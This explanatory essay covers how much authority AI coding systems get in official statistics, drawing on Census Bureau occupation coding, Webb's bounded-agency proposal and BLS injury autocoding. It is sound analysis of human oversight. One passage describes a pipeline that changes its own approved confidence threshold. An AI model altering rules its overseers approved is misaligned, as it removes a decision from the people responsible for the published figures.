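# How much decision authority to give AI in official statistics and other high-stakes government work

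## The work, the decisions in it and the forms of human approval

Official statistics are figures that a state's statistical offices produce and publish under professional and legal standards, such as population counts, unemployment rates, price indices and tables of who works in which trade. To produce them, an office turns millions of answers and administrative records into tables. This involves many small decisions, such as which category an answer belongs in or what value to enter when an answer is missing. Clerks and statisticians once made nearly all of these decisions. Software now makes many of them, and offices use AI models for some that depend on reading ordinary language. Each office therefore has to settle which decisions a system may complete by itself and which need a person's approval first. Benefit offices and other parts of government face the same choice.

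The figures matter because governments act on them, often by formula. In the United States, the census count determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. Funding programmes divide money among places according to estimates of population or income, and central banks watch employment and prices. Fienberg, Hoeksema and Jost (2024), writing for an advocacy coalition called the Census Project, describe how public bodies use the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's continuous household survey, to allocate funds and plan services. Errors in such a survey cause harm by making the totals wrong. People are not told how their own records were coded, so they do not appeal.

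The kind of error also matters. Clerks' occasional mistakes are scattered, and some cancel out in a large table, but a mistake in a rule or program has the same effect in every record to which the rule applies.

### One answer on its way to a table

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the standard description of statistical production, the *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025), on behalf of the world's statistical community. The model divides production into eight phases, and offices may repeat steps or run them in parallel. One reply to the American Community Survey (ACS) illustrates the phases that matter here. The form asks for the employer's name, the kind of business, the main occupation and the duties. Suppose someone who looks after a bank's computers gives answers that amount to "I do IT for a bank".

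During collection, the respondent decides what to write, and the office decides whether the reply is complete enough to use. Automatic checks can catch an empty or impossible entry as the person types. Errors are easy to correct at this point because the office can still ask the household.

The next step is coding, which means assigning standard classification codes to a written answer. This answer needs one code for industry and one for occupation. The industry code is easy to get wrong because "IT" suggests the information sector (sector 51). The North American Industry Classification System sorts workers by what their employer does, so the respondent belongs under finance and insurance (sector 52). The occupation code does fall under computing work.

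*From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes who makes this decision today. Until the 2012 data year, clerks reviewed and coded every ACS case. A program using a dictionary of past answers then took over a minority of cases, and in late 2025 the Census Bureau put a large language model into production. The model now assigns both codes in 52 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for the older program, and clerks handle the rest. At the setting the developers describe, the model's error rate is about 6 percent, which is also the maximum the Census Bureau allows its clerks.

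The survey produces more than two million of these answers a year, so roughly a million are now coded without a clerk's decision. If the 6 percent error rate holds across that million, about 60,000 cases a year enter the file with a wrong code. Clerks working to the same limit could make just as many mistakes. The difference is whether the mistakes have a common cause, which an overall error rate cannot show.

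The Census Bureau's rules do not require a person to approve each code. Its *Statistical Quality Standard C3* requires staff to set accuracy levels in advance, test the coding system, monitor the results and correct any problems they find, including the causes of systematic errors. Errors are still easy to fix at this stage because the written answer is on file and someone can code it again.

Editing means finding and correcting values that cannot be right. The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C2* gives the example of a respondent who is five years old and married. For the bank worker, a check might compare the job with the person's age. Specialists write the rules, software applies them to all the records, and analysts correct some cases by hand. In the ACS routine that the Census Bureau described in 2009, coding ran every month, while editing began only after a full year of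 files had come in. Standard C2 advises staff to flag changed values and keep the originals alongside the new ones, so an office that follows it can reverse a bad edit until it publishes the tables.

When a respondent leaves the wage question blank, the office imputes a plausible figure, sometimes by borrowing one from a donor. *Terms & Definitions*, an Office of Hawaiian Affairs glossary that reproduces the Census Bureau's wording, lists the possible donors as other people in the household, other households, or people with similar characteristics. Statisticians decide what counts as similar, and a program picks the donor. If occupation is one of the characteristics, a wrong occupation code can also produce a wrong wage. The wrong wage is harder to spot than the wrong code because it looks ordinary. Staff can undo it only if someone traces it back to the code.

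Weighting sets how many people each respondent represents. The Census Bureau adjusts the ACS weights so that the survey's totals agree with its population figures by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. Statisticians choose the method and software does the arithmetic, and a single choice of method can change every estimate in the survey. For example, according to the Census Bureau's *Population Controls and Other Methodology for the 2024 ACS 1-Year Estimates*, a better method of estimating migration led to a cumulative increase of about 5 million people in the population total to which the survey is weighted. A mistake in this step would affect the estimates just as widely, but the office can correct it before publication by running the weights and tables again.

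The disclosure checks come next, and they protect respondents' identities. A table of IT workers in the banks of one small county might contain a single person. The Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board rules on such cases. The Bureau explained in 2009 that the board may require changes to the individual records in a public file and may restrict how small an area the published estimates can cover. Staff can fix a failure with some extra work if they notice it the day before release, but they have no remedy after release because other people already have copies.

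The last step is human sign-off in the strict sense, meaning that a named person must approve the output before the office may use or publish it. For a Census Bureau publication, the bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard E3* requires approval from the author's supervisor, the division or office chief and an associate director. A subject expert, normally from outside the author's branch, checks the content, and a statistical reviewer checks the calculations. The content review covers the documentation for data sets but not the data sets themselves. The chief also carries out a policy review and may not delegate it.

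All of these people approve a product, and they see only its totals, comparisons and footnotes. Nobody at this point rereads individual answers such as "I do IT for a bank", so they notice a coding error only if it is large enough to distort a total.

An error of that size got into the 2024 figures. A planned change to the coding procedures sent answers that belonged under several occupations into one residual category, "Office and Administrative Support Workers, All Other", and the estimate for that category rose. The Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* (2025) attributes the rise to the coding change, based on an analysis of written answers from 2023 and 2024, and advises caution in comparisons over time. Staff have since adjusted the procedures, but the error, which predates the language model, also affected the first several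 months of 2025 data. An office with clerks, quality standards and a chain of approvals can still publish a systematic error, and any fair test of AI has to use that as its baseline.

### Five positions of control

An office can divide the coding task between person and machine in at least five ways. The table lists them from the least independent machine to the most.

| Position | What happens to "I do IT for a bank" | When a person looks |
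|---|---|---|
| A person decides with AI information | The system displays the rule about employers and some similar past answers; a clerk chooses the code | Before the code counts, in every case |
| AI proposes and a person approves | The system suggests "finance and insurance"; the code counts only after a clerk accepts it | Before the code counts, in every case |
| AI acts and a person reviews afterwards | The code enters the file at once; a clerk checks it later | After the code is in use |
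| AI acts and escalates exceptions | The code enters the file if its score is high; otherwise a clerk gets the case | Only in the exceptions |
| AI acts with no review | The code enters the file and stays there | Never |

Steps in the same production process can be at different positions. ACS coding is at the fourth position, while the release of ACS tables is at the first or second, depending on how much the machine prepared. Some practitioners argue that anything bound for publication should stay within the first two positions, but the ACS has already gone beyond them for its occupation and industry codes.

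A person settles every case in both of the first two positions, but the clerk starts from the respondent's words in the first and from the machine's answer in the second. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. If the system suggests "information" for the bank worker, a clerk who has hundreds of cases waiting and has found the last fifty suggestions correct may well press "accept". The record then shows a human approval, although the machine in effect made the decision alone.

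Review after the fact has a different weakness, which is that it may come too late. It can work well for coding, where months may pass between assigning a code and publishing the table, but it is useless for preventing disclosure, because the harm is complete once the table is published.

Escalation means passing a case to a person because a rule requires it or because the system's score is low. Most such systems use a confidence threshold, the score above which the office accepts the machine's answer without human review. In the tests that Beckhusen and colleagues describe, a threshold of 0.82 gave the 6 percent error rate. An office can set the threshold by comparing machine codes with trusted ones at different scores. But a wrong answer can still get a high score. A model that has learned to associate "IT" with the information sector might put the bank worker there with a score of 0.95,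 and no clerk would see the case.

Offices guard against this with an audit sample, in which people recheck a random selection of the cases the machine accepted. The sample must include cases with high scores, because escalation misses the errors there. The recheck also needs a gold standard, which is a set of cases whose right answers experts have settled. An office can score both people and machines on it. Ordinary clerks' codes do not qualify, because the Census Bureau tolerates errors in up to 6 percent of them, and a model that always agreed with the clerks would repeat their mistakes.

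### Autonomy and decision authority

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. In a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that one system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

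A single scale also combines decision authority and autonomy, which an office can set separately. Decision authority, or agency, is the set of decisions that a system has permission to make. Autonomy is how little human involvement the system needs while it uses that authority. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats the two as separate axes for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that choose and carry out several steps with tools to reach a goal.

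One of their examples is an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings on an internal dashboard. It is high in autonomy because it works almost without supervision, but low in agency because it can only read outside sources. The statistical equivalent would be a program that monitors incoming codes all night and reports odd jumps but cannot change any codes. The opposite case is a tool that can update official records or send formal notices, but takes each step only when an official triggers it. In a statistical office, that might be an assistant that can change the codes, edits and weights, but only when a statistician gives the command.

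Safin and Balta define agency by what a system's tools and data allow it to perceive and affect. A system may be able to do more than it is permitted to do. If a coding system is instructed never to touch the weights but its login lets it overwrite them, its authority is broader in practice than its instructions suggest. To enforce the limit, an office has to remove the access as well.

They also argue that the two axes constrain each other. The more a system does without people, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its agency should be limited to what it can do reliably alone. Their argument is qualitative, with a sketch of the trade-off but no measurements, so it gives offices no figure to apply. Their distinction between two ways of stopping for a person is more useful in practice. A checkpoint always stops the work at a fixed step, however good the output looks, while escalation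 stops it only when the system's own assessment calls for it. The approval before release is a checkpoint, and it would catch the bank worker's wrong code only if a reviewer could see it. The confidence threshold is a form of escalation, and it would catch the code only if the score happened to be low.

They also separate who approves an action from whether anyone can undo it. Reversibility depends on the action itself and on how difficult it is to undo. For example, a code in a working file can be reversed as long as the written answer is kept beside it, whether a person or a system entered the code, but a published table cannot be reversed even if an associate director signed it.

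## Bounded agency: the proposal that AI proposes and a person approves

Bounded agency is a design in which a system acts only within a written scope and passes specified decisions to a person. Brock Webb's *AI for Official Statistics* (2026), an online textbook for government statisticians, argues for a strict form in which, by default, the AI proposes and a person approves anything that goes into published statistics. Webb places federal statistical work in the first two of the five positions of control described in the previous section.

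Webb works at the US Census Bureau. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences, in *AI Day for Federal Statistics 2026 Highlights Expanding Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists him as a Census Bureau speaker at a meeting in Washington that April. His slides for the meeting, *Building with MCP, Agentic Systems, and Open Data* (2026), carry a disclaimer that he does not speak for the bureau. In the foreword to a companion book, *AI Workflow Design for Official Statistics* (2026), he says he wrote the book in a personal capacity and that it is not an official publication of any federal body. His proposal is best read as an experienced practitioner's argument, and the bureau's own coding of the American Community Survey (ACS) already departs from it.

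The argument starts from the idea that authority is a design choice. Someone decides whether the industry code a language model produces goes to a clerk as a suggestion or straight into the file. Webb advises starting with the least authority that gets the task done and adding more only when needed. He also warns that many tasks need no AI agent, since a lookup table can handle common job titles and is easier to audit.

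He gives three reasons for caution. First, a statistical office is legally responsible for its figures, and a system that makes an error cannot take over that responsibility. Second, outsiders must be able to check and reproduce published statistics. Third, an error in official figures damages public trust in the institution as well as in the estimate.

These are good reasons for care, but weaker reasons for having a person approve every output. The office is responsible for a wrong code whether or not a clerk clicked "accept". Webb agrees that if a system makes the same error in 100,000 cases, the people who built and deployed it have to answer for it. Auditability mainly requires good records, and a program that logs each input, answer, score and model version may leave a better trail than a clerk who just types a code. Webb himself rules out chat sessions for published statistics because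 a chat leaves no proper log and the same question may get a different answer next time. Public trust is an empirical matter, and he offers no evidence that people trust figures more when a clerk has approved each code.

### Three conditions for granting more authority

Webb allows an office to move beyond the first two positions only if there are too many decisions for human review to be practical, someone can catch and correct errors before they reach published data, and the harm from an error is proportionate to the review work saved. He thinks federal statistical production almost never meets all three conditions for full autonomy, the position in which nobody reviews anything. He does not say how often it meets them for the positions in between.

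Occupation coding is a good test because the volume is large. Beckhusen and colleagues report that the language model now used for the ACS sends clerks about 500,000 fewer cases a year than the older program did. Still, "impractical" is a strong word for having clerks code every case. They used to do so, and the bureau automated part of the work to lower costs. Webb estimates that a clerk codes 400 to 800 descriptions a day. At that pace, the survey's two million answers a year would take 2,500 to 5,000 working days, or roughly a dozen to two dozen full-time clerks. An office could pay for that if it had to, so the volume condition is really about money and what else those clerks could be doing.

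Checking a code also takes almost as much work as assigning one. In *The Code Says 999999*, a case from Webb's companion book, a respondent entered 999999 as an industry code and described the business as fixing toilets and sinks in people's houses. A model can replace the bad code with the one for plumbing contractors. But if 200,000 records need such a correction and a person must approve each one, someone has to read 200,000 descriptions, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

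Staff can still correct coding errors before publication, but only if somebody looks for them. Webb recommends auditing 5 to 10 percent of the codes that the machine accepts by itself. For the roughly one million ACS cases that the model now codes each year, this would mean 50,000 to 100,000 rechecks, which is plenty for estimating the overall error rate but would include few cases from a small occupation. If the model accepts 200 cases in a rare trade, a 5 percent sample contains about ten of them, and a serious problem might show up as two wrong codes. An office that cares about small categories has to sample them more heavily.

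One wrong occupation code does very little harm, and a clerk would make some of the same mistakes, so the review work saved easily outweighs the harm. That changes when many errors have a common cause, as they did when a coding change enlarged the residual category for office workers in the 2024 figures. Occupation coding therefore passes the test if, but only if, the office has an audit that can find errors of that kind.

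The decision to release a headline figure, such as the monthly unemployment rate, fails all three conditions and belongs with a named person. There is only one number to approve, so volume is no obstacle to review. Once the figure is published, it is too late to catch an error. Letting AI decide would save a few hours of senior staff time, but central banks and markets might act on a mistake within minutes.

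The conditions can also lead to different levels of authority for similar steps. Imputation can involve as many records as coding, but its errors are harder to catch, so high volume alone would not justify giving AI the same authority over it.

Webb does not say how much volume is too much or what cost is proportionate, so each office would have to decide. Applied honestly, though, the conditions support different levels of AI authority for coding and for release, which is hard to reconcile with a single default for everything an office publishes.

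### Writing the boundary down

Webb provides a specification template that turns a grant of authority into something staff can check. It opens with a sentence that states the system's role, the narrow outcome it should produce and the value of that outcome. The designers then fill in a set of limits, and the design is not ready for review until they can fill every blank. The table applies the template to the coding of jobs, combining Webb's sample entries with details that suit the ACS.

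| Part of the template | A possible entry for a coding system |
|---|---|
| What it may see | The respondent's written answers, the official code lists, codes from earlier years |
| What it may do | Look up reference tables and assign a code with a confidence rating |
| What it must never do | Change the respondent's words, contact the household, write to the production database |
| When it must stop and ask | Low confidence, more than one possible industry, an answer not in English, fewer than five words |
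| What people review | New instructions and thresholds before use; a random sample of accepted codes afterwards |
| What it must record | Input, output, confidence, model version and time, for every decision |
| What counts as success or failure | The target error rate, accuracy for each population group, and the result that triggers a rollback |

The stopping rules come from a sample set of instructions that Webb wrote for an industry-coding assistant. An ordinary program could check two of them, and "I do IT for a bank" passes both because it is in English and has six words. The other rules depend on the model to detect that the answer involves both banking and information technology, or to report low confidence. A model that has wrongly learned to put every IT worker in the information sector will do neither, so it will assign the wrong code and continue without breaking its instructions.

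This is why the review and logging entries matter as much as the stopping rules. Webb suggests that staff ask whether they would sign their name to each action, and keep every "no" as a future test case. For agents that work over several sessions, he adds a check that earlier decisions have not been lost.

### The Federal Survey Concept Mapper

Webb's main demonstration is the Federal Survey Concept Mapper. The Census Bureau runs dozens of surveys whose questions overlap, and nobody had fully mapped the questions to the bureau's list of official concepts. The project sorted about 7,000 questions from 46 surveys into that list. Webb reports that it took about two hours and $15 in fees to AI model providers, and that it sent fewer than 1 percent of the questions to people.

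*Classification & Coding Workflows* (2026), a chapter of Webb's companion book, gives the fullest account. There were 6,954 questions and a list of 152 subtopics under five broad topics. Webb first tried a cheaper method, which scored how similar each question was to each label. It failed completely because a hundred-word question was about equally similar to every two-word label.

He then gave each question to two language models from different companies, neither of which saw the other's answer. In 68.5 percent of cases they chose the same topic and subtopic, and the program accepted the result. In another 11.8 percent they chose different topics but both reported confidence of at least 0.90, so the program kept both topics, one as primary and one as secondary. The remaining 19.7 percent went to a third, more capable model, which read both answers and gave a reasoned verdict. This third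 model could pass a case to a person if it was too ambiguous, and 38 questions, or 0.55 percent, went to human experts.

So the arbitrator dealt with about 1,370 questions, and people decided 38 of them. Everything else received its label without anyone approving it.

Webb checked some of the questions with two topics by hand and found the labels defensible. He says that this was not a designed sample and that he kept no log of the individual checks. He argues that this was enough because a wrong topic would only cause some extra comparisons later in the project. That is a fair use of his own proportionality condition, but by the same condition the result does not carry over to production, where a wrong occupation code in the ACS goes into a published table.

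The accounts of the project also differ on the acceptance rule and the figures. In the first book, the program accepts an agreed label only when confidence is above 0.90, and only 2 to 3 percent of questions span two concepts. In the companion book, agreement is enough, the 0.90 limit applies to disagreements, and 11.8 percent of questions span two concepts. Another chapter, *The Ensemble & Multi-Model Playbook* (2026), says people reviewed about 3 percent. That might be a share of the arbitrated questions, since 38 out of 1,370 is 2.8 percent, but Webb does not describe it that way. The detailed routing figures are safer to use because they add up to 100 percent.

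The first book says the project had a complete audit trail, but in *Classification & Coding Workflows* Webb writes that he needed several days to reconstruct which model versions, instructions and decisions had produced the results, because he had not recorded them from the start. Auditability was one of his three reasons for bounded agency, and the project he used to showcase the approach initially fell short of it. He rightly concludes that everything should be logged from the first run.

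The $15 covers only the first classification of the questions. *Evaluation by Design* (2026), a later chapter, puts the fees for all the steps at under $100, and Webb says that the human work of designing, debugging and validating the system cost far more than the fees.

### What the agreement figures measure

Webb measures how well the models agreed with a statistic called kappa. Two raters who label at random will sometimes match by luck, especially when a few categories are very common. Kappa removes that luck:

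kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the Concept Mapper, the two models chose the same broad topic for about 89 percent of questions, and Webb reports a kappa of 0.839. Together these imply chance agreement of about 32 percent, since (0.89 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32) is about 0.84. Five topics used equally often would give chance agreement of only 20 percent, so some topics must have been much more common than others. For the 152 subtopics, kappa fell to 0.687. A common convention labels values above 0.80 "almost perfect" and values between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial".

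*Evaluation by Design* gives two more values for the same project, which do not contradict the 0.839 because they come from a later task. In that task, three models from three companies judged whether the two questions in each of 1,598 pairs could be harmonised, meaning whether their answers could be made comparable. Webb measured the models' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters, and got 0.537. Three stronger models then arbitrated by reviewing every pair and reached 0.843. At the end, 142 pairs needed expert review.

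Webb takes the rise in agreement as evidence that the task is well defined, but it may also have happened because the stronger models read all the earlier judgments before giving their own. He hid the company names and shuffled the order, which guards against favouring one company or whichever judgment came first. All three models still worked from the same notes, though, and this can increase agreement without making the judgments more accurate.

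Two models can agree and still be wrong, even if neither sees the other's answers. Suppose each codes 85 percent of cases correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in about 72 percent of cases and both are wrong in about 2 percent. If an office accepts only the codes on which they agree, at most about 3 percent of the accepted codes will be wrong. But if the models make exactly the same mistakes, they agree every time and kappa is a perfect 1, yet 15 percent of the accepted codes are wrong.

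Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. In *The Ensemble & Multi-Model Playbook*, Webb notes that models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and that their errors remain substantially correlated on hard cases. He also says in *Evaluation by Design* that agreement between models is not ground truth. Two models that both link "IT" with the information sector would agree on the wrong code for the bank worker, and because they agreed, no arbitrator would see the case.

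A high confidence score does not show that a label is correct. Webb warns that a language model can report the same high confidence for a wrong answer as for a right one, yet his program uses a score of 0.90 to decide which disagreements to keep. The ACS developers chose their threshold by measuring the error rate it produced. Measuring the Concept Mapper's error rate would require comparing its labels with a gold standard. Webb kept a small set of questions with known answers to track changes between model versions, but the results he reports are about agreement, cost and routing. His "categorization success rate" of about 99 percent seems to be the share of questions that received a label, not the share that received the right one.

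### Approving outputs or approving rules

The proposal's default is that a person approves whatever goes into published statistics. Its showcase accepts more than 99 percent of cases without a person's approval, but the labels in the showcase were not official figures. Webb's advice on survey coding is in tension with the default, because survey codes do go into published statistics. He recommends that the office accept the model's code automatically when confidence is above a threshold, send less certain cases to a clerk with the model's suggestion, and give unclear cases to a clerk for full coding.

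(The accuracy figures in that part of the book come from a simulated set of 200 descriptions, and the costs are Webb's estimates. They illustrate how to evaluate a system and say nothing about how well a real one performs.)

The two positions can be reconciled if "approve" has two meanings. A person can approve each output, as a clerk does when accepting a suggested code, or approve the rules for producing outputs, which set the scope, the threshold, the cases that must go to a clerk and the size of the audit sample. Webb's slogan suggests approving each output. His template fits approving the rules better, because it has separate entries for review before and after an action, and review afterwards would be pointless if a person had already approved every output. He also calls the threshold a policy decision that depends on the consequences of an error, and a person should sign off on that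 kind of decision.

For coding, the more workable reading is that a person approves the rules. People then make a few decisions that they can examine properly, instead of hundreds of thousands of small ones that, as Webb fears, tired reviewers may approve in bulk. The distinction hardly matters for a headline figure, because a person can approve both the single output and the method behind it.

But approving rules is useful only if the approver has seen evidence about errors. A manager who approves a threshold of 0.90 because two models usually agree still does not know how many codes will be wrong. The manager needs test results against a gold standard, including for small categories, and an error rate at which the system must stop.

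The rules also have to stay as approved. As an example of AI behaviour, Webb describes a pipeline that adjusts its own confidence threshold according to the error rate in each batch. This may be sensible engineering, but it lets the system make a decision that was meant for a person. An office that relies on approved rules should prohibit such adjustments or set firm limits on them. A new model version can also change how an approved rule works, even if the threshold stays the same, because a score of 0.90 may correspond to a different error rate. Webb recommends fixing the exact version in use and, before any upgrade, repeating the evaluation and having a person approve the rules again.

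## Injury coding by machine at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the main US figures on employment, prices and working conditions, began accepting machine-assigned codes in its injury survey in 2014. It has checked codes from both the machine and its own clerks against a gold standard, and it publishes the share of codes that the machine assigns each year. The record covers a decade, during which BLS twice returned a large part of the work to people.

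The Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects data from a sample of employers on nonfatal injuries and illnesses at work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* of 2025, employers supplied details of about 281,000 cases a year in 2021 and 2022. Safety regulators, state health officials and researchers use the results to decide which hazards to work on. If a table undercounts falls from ladders, for example, prevention money could go to other hazards.

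### Six codes for one accident

For each case, the employer gives a job title and says what the employee was doing, what happened, what the injury was and what object or substance caused it. The BLS economist Alexander Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, gives the example of a "sanitation worker" who was mopping a gym floor, slipped where it was wet, fell and fractured an arm. The case receives these codes:

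| What the code records | Code for this accident |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 37-2011, janitor |
| Nature of the injury | 111, fracture |
| Part of the body | 420, arm |
| Event | 422, fall, slipping |
| Source | 6620, floor |

A sixth code records a secondary source, meaning a further object or substance involved, although most cases have none.

A program could try to do this with handwritten rules, such as giving the janitor code to every job title that contains "janitor". That rule would miss the worker in the gym and most other janitors and cleaners. *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure, 2014) reports that the 10,325 janitors and cleaners in the 2011 survey had more than 2,000 different job titles, and that over 80 percent of the cases had titles with neither "janitor" nor "cleaner" in them. Clerks could handle this variety, but the first round of coding took them about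 25,000 hours a year, or five minutes per case, and finding and correcting errors took more time.

BLS therefore trained a model on cases that clerks had already coded. The first version used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each word or other feature a weight for each possible code. To code a new case, the program adds up the weights of the features it contains, which produces a total for every code, and converts the totals into probabilities:

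probability of a code = exp(total for that code) ÷ sum of exp(total) over all codes

The features include combinations of job title and industry, so "sanitation" can count towards janitor at a school and towards refuse collector at a waste company. The program picks the code with the highest probability. If that probability exceeds a threshold, BLS accepts the code; otherwise, a person assigns it. BLS applies this test to each code separately, so the program may code the gym worker's broken arm while a person codes the fall.

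BLS has replaced the model twice. From 2018 to 2020 it used a neural network that reads words letter by letter and takes their order into account. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh 2024) gives examples of what had caused trouble before, such as the spelling "lansaper" for landscaper and the difference between a man falling on a car and a car falling on a man. Since 2021 (2020 in one BLS document) the survey has used a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. BLS built it by further training an open-source language model on injury cases.

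The table gives the percentage of Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII) codes that the machine assigned in selected years. The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Event | Source | Secondary source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
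| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 14 | 25 | 0 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 73 | 71 | 91 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 50 | 73 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 79 |

Across all six codes, the machine's share was about 85 percent in 2019 and about 92 percent in 2021 and 2022. BLS expanded its use of the model gradually. Oh notes that the agency initially used it only for review. According to *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017), people also reviewed the codes that the machine assigned in the early years. BLS also considered having the machine only suggest codes, and Kaplan (2015) designed a trial of that arrangement in *Note to Reviewer*.

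### Clerks and machine against a gold standard

In his first comparison, in 2014, Measure gave 1,000 cases to trained coders with the existing codes hidden, then scored both the coders and the machine by how often they matched those codes. For occupation, logistic regression matched 77.5 percent and the coders 64.4 percent. But the existing codes were the survey's ordinary output and contained errors, and the machine had learned from codes of the same kind, so part of its lead may have come from imitating past practice.

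For the later test, BLS built a gold standard from 1,000 cases drawn at random from the 2011 survey. Three coding experts in different regions coded each case without seeing the original codes or discussing their choices, and specialists in the national office settled any disagreements. Measure then scored the machine, which had trained on other cases, and the original 2011 codes against this standard. The human score therefore reflects the whole normal process, in which a clerk chose a code, a program checked it for consistency, and both state or regional staff and national staff carried out reviews.

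| Percentage correct | Normal human process | First machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| Nature | 82.0 | 88.2 | 91.1 |
| Part of body | 84.6 | 87.4 | 91.9 |
| Event | 52.2 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| Source | 62.7 | 65.8 | 75.8 |

The first two columns come from Measure's slides. The machine's scores there almost certainly describe the logistic regression model in his 2017 paper, since they are very close to that model's scores. The last column comes from the paper, which gives slightly different human scores, such as 80.4 percent for nature. Based on the paper's figures, the neural network made 39 percent fewer errors than the human process.

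This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a person should decide or approve every code. The human process included several layers of review, but its final codes were less accurate than the machine's on all five measures. The survey collected about 265,000 cases a year between 2012 and 2018. At that volume, human coding would produce about 16,000 more wrong occupation codes a year than the machine (a gap of 6 percentage points) and about 25,000 more wrong event codes (a gap of 9.5 points). Having people code every case would also have taken more staff time.

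A machine can learn from clerks' codes and then outperform the clerks, probably because many of the clerks' mistakes are scattered. If seven clerks in ten give a description the right code and the others choose various wrong ones, the right code is still the most common, and a model trained on many such cases will learn it and apply it every time. The model will also learn any mistake that most clerks share.

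With 1,000 test cases, chance alone can move each score by two or three points in either direction, so the first machine's lead is less secure for part of body and source than for event. Some of the errors are also open to dispute. When the experts coded the cases independently, any two of them agreed on the occupation only 70.4 percent of the time on average. Measure gives the example of a worker described as "firefighter/paramedic". The classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics, and neither a model nor a clerk can tell from the job title which one applies.

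Many users need only broad groups, which the first two digits of a code identify. At that level, logistic regression was slightly behind the human process for event (81.4 percent against 82.1) and source (77.1 against 78.7), but ahead on the other codes. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they mean that logistic regression's clear advantage on event came from the more detailed digits. The neural network beat the human process at both levels of detail.

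A score for individual codes is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the totals an office publishes. Suppose that 100 workers fell from ladders. One coder finds 70 of them and wrongly adds 30 other cases, which makes 60 errors but a correct total of 100. Another finds 80 and adds none, which makes 20 errors but a total that is 20 percent too low. The second coder would get the higher accuracy score. Measure does report an average that gives rare codes as much weight as common ones and reflects both the true cases a coder misses and the false ones it adds. The first machine also led on this average, with 53.6 against 46.4 for occupation, but he does not compare the totals.

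The figures are also old. The gold-standard cases date from 2011, and the models in the 2017 paper were trained on cases collected between 2011 and 2015, so the test measures their performance on familiar kinds of accident. BLS describes the transformer as more accurate than its predecessors but gives no test scores for it in its accounts of the system.

### Choosing the threshold

An office can divide a survey's cases between people and the machine so that each codes the cases it handles better. Measure describes a simple way to choose the threshold that divides them. The office tests every threshold from 0 to 100 percent on the gold-standard cases, using the machine's code for cases that score above the threshold and the human code for cases below it. It then keeps the threshold that produces the most correct codes.

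For any threshold, the result is:

combined accuracy = (share of cases above × machine's accuracy there) + (share below × people's accuracy there)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 700 of 1,000 cases lie above the threshold. The machine codes 85 percent of these correctly, and people code 75 percent correctly. The other 300 are harder, and the machine codes 50 percent of them correctly, while people code 55 percent correctly.

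| Who codes | Right above the threshold | Right below it | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People code everything | 525 | 165 | 690 (69.0%) |
| The machine codes everything | 595 | 150 | 745 (74.5%) |
| The machine codes above, people below | 595 | 165 | 760 (76.0%) |

Dividing the work between people and the machine gives the best result. People are less accurate than the machine overall, but they add 15 correct answers because they are more accurate than it on the cases they are given.

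The best threshold may still be lower. Lowering it slightly moves only the cases between the old and new thresholds from people to the machine, so it helps if the machine is more accurate than people on those cases. Suppose 100 of the 300 harder cases lie just below the threshold, and the machine gets 62 of them right while people get 59. Moving them to the machine raises the total number correct from 760 to 763. The office should keep lowering the threshold until it reaches cases on which the two are equally accurate.

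Each kind of code therefore needs its own threshold. Clerks got only about half of the event codes right, so a machine answer with a 60 percent chance of being correct could well be an improvement. For part of body, where clerks were right about 85 percent of the time, the same answer would usually be worse than theirs. A fixed error limit, such as the 6 percent that the Census Bureau allows its clerks in the American Community Survey, ignores this difference. Holding the machine to 6 percent on event codes would leave most of them to people who are wrong nearly half the time. Measure's method gets the best quality available from an office's existing staff and machine, but a fixed limit makes more sense when the office has to guarantee a certain quality.

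The method assumes that clerks will do as well on the leftover cases as they did when those cases were mixed in with easy ones. They may do better if they have more time for each case, or worse if a full day of hard cases tires them. An office should also check the chosen threshold on new cases, because a threshold picked as the best of a hundred on one sample did well partly by luck.

### Calibration and the held-back sample

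The threshold is useful only if a high score means the code is likely to be right. A model is well calibrated when its scores match its actual success rate, so that about 80 percent of the codes scored 0.80 are correct. Measure reports that the injury model's predicted probabilities roughly equalled the true ones.

The search for a threshold does not strictly require calibrated scores. If every score were half what it should be, the search would find a lower threshold and divide the cases the same way. Calibration matters when the office applies the threshold to new cases whose correct codes it does not know. If the model is well calibrated and 1,000 accepted codes have an average score of 0.90, the office can estimate that about 100 are wrong without rechecking any.

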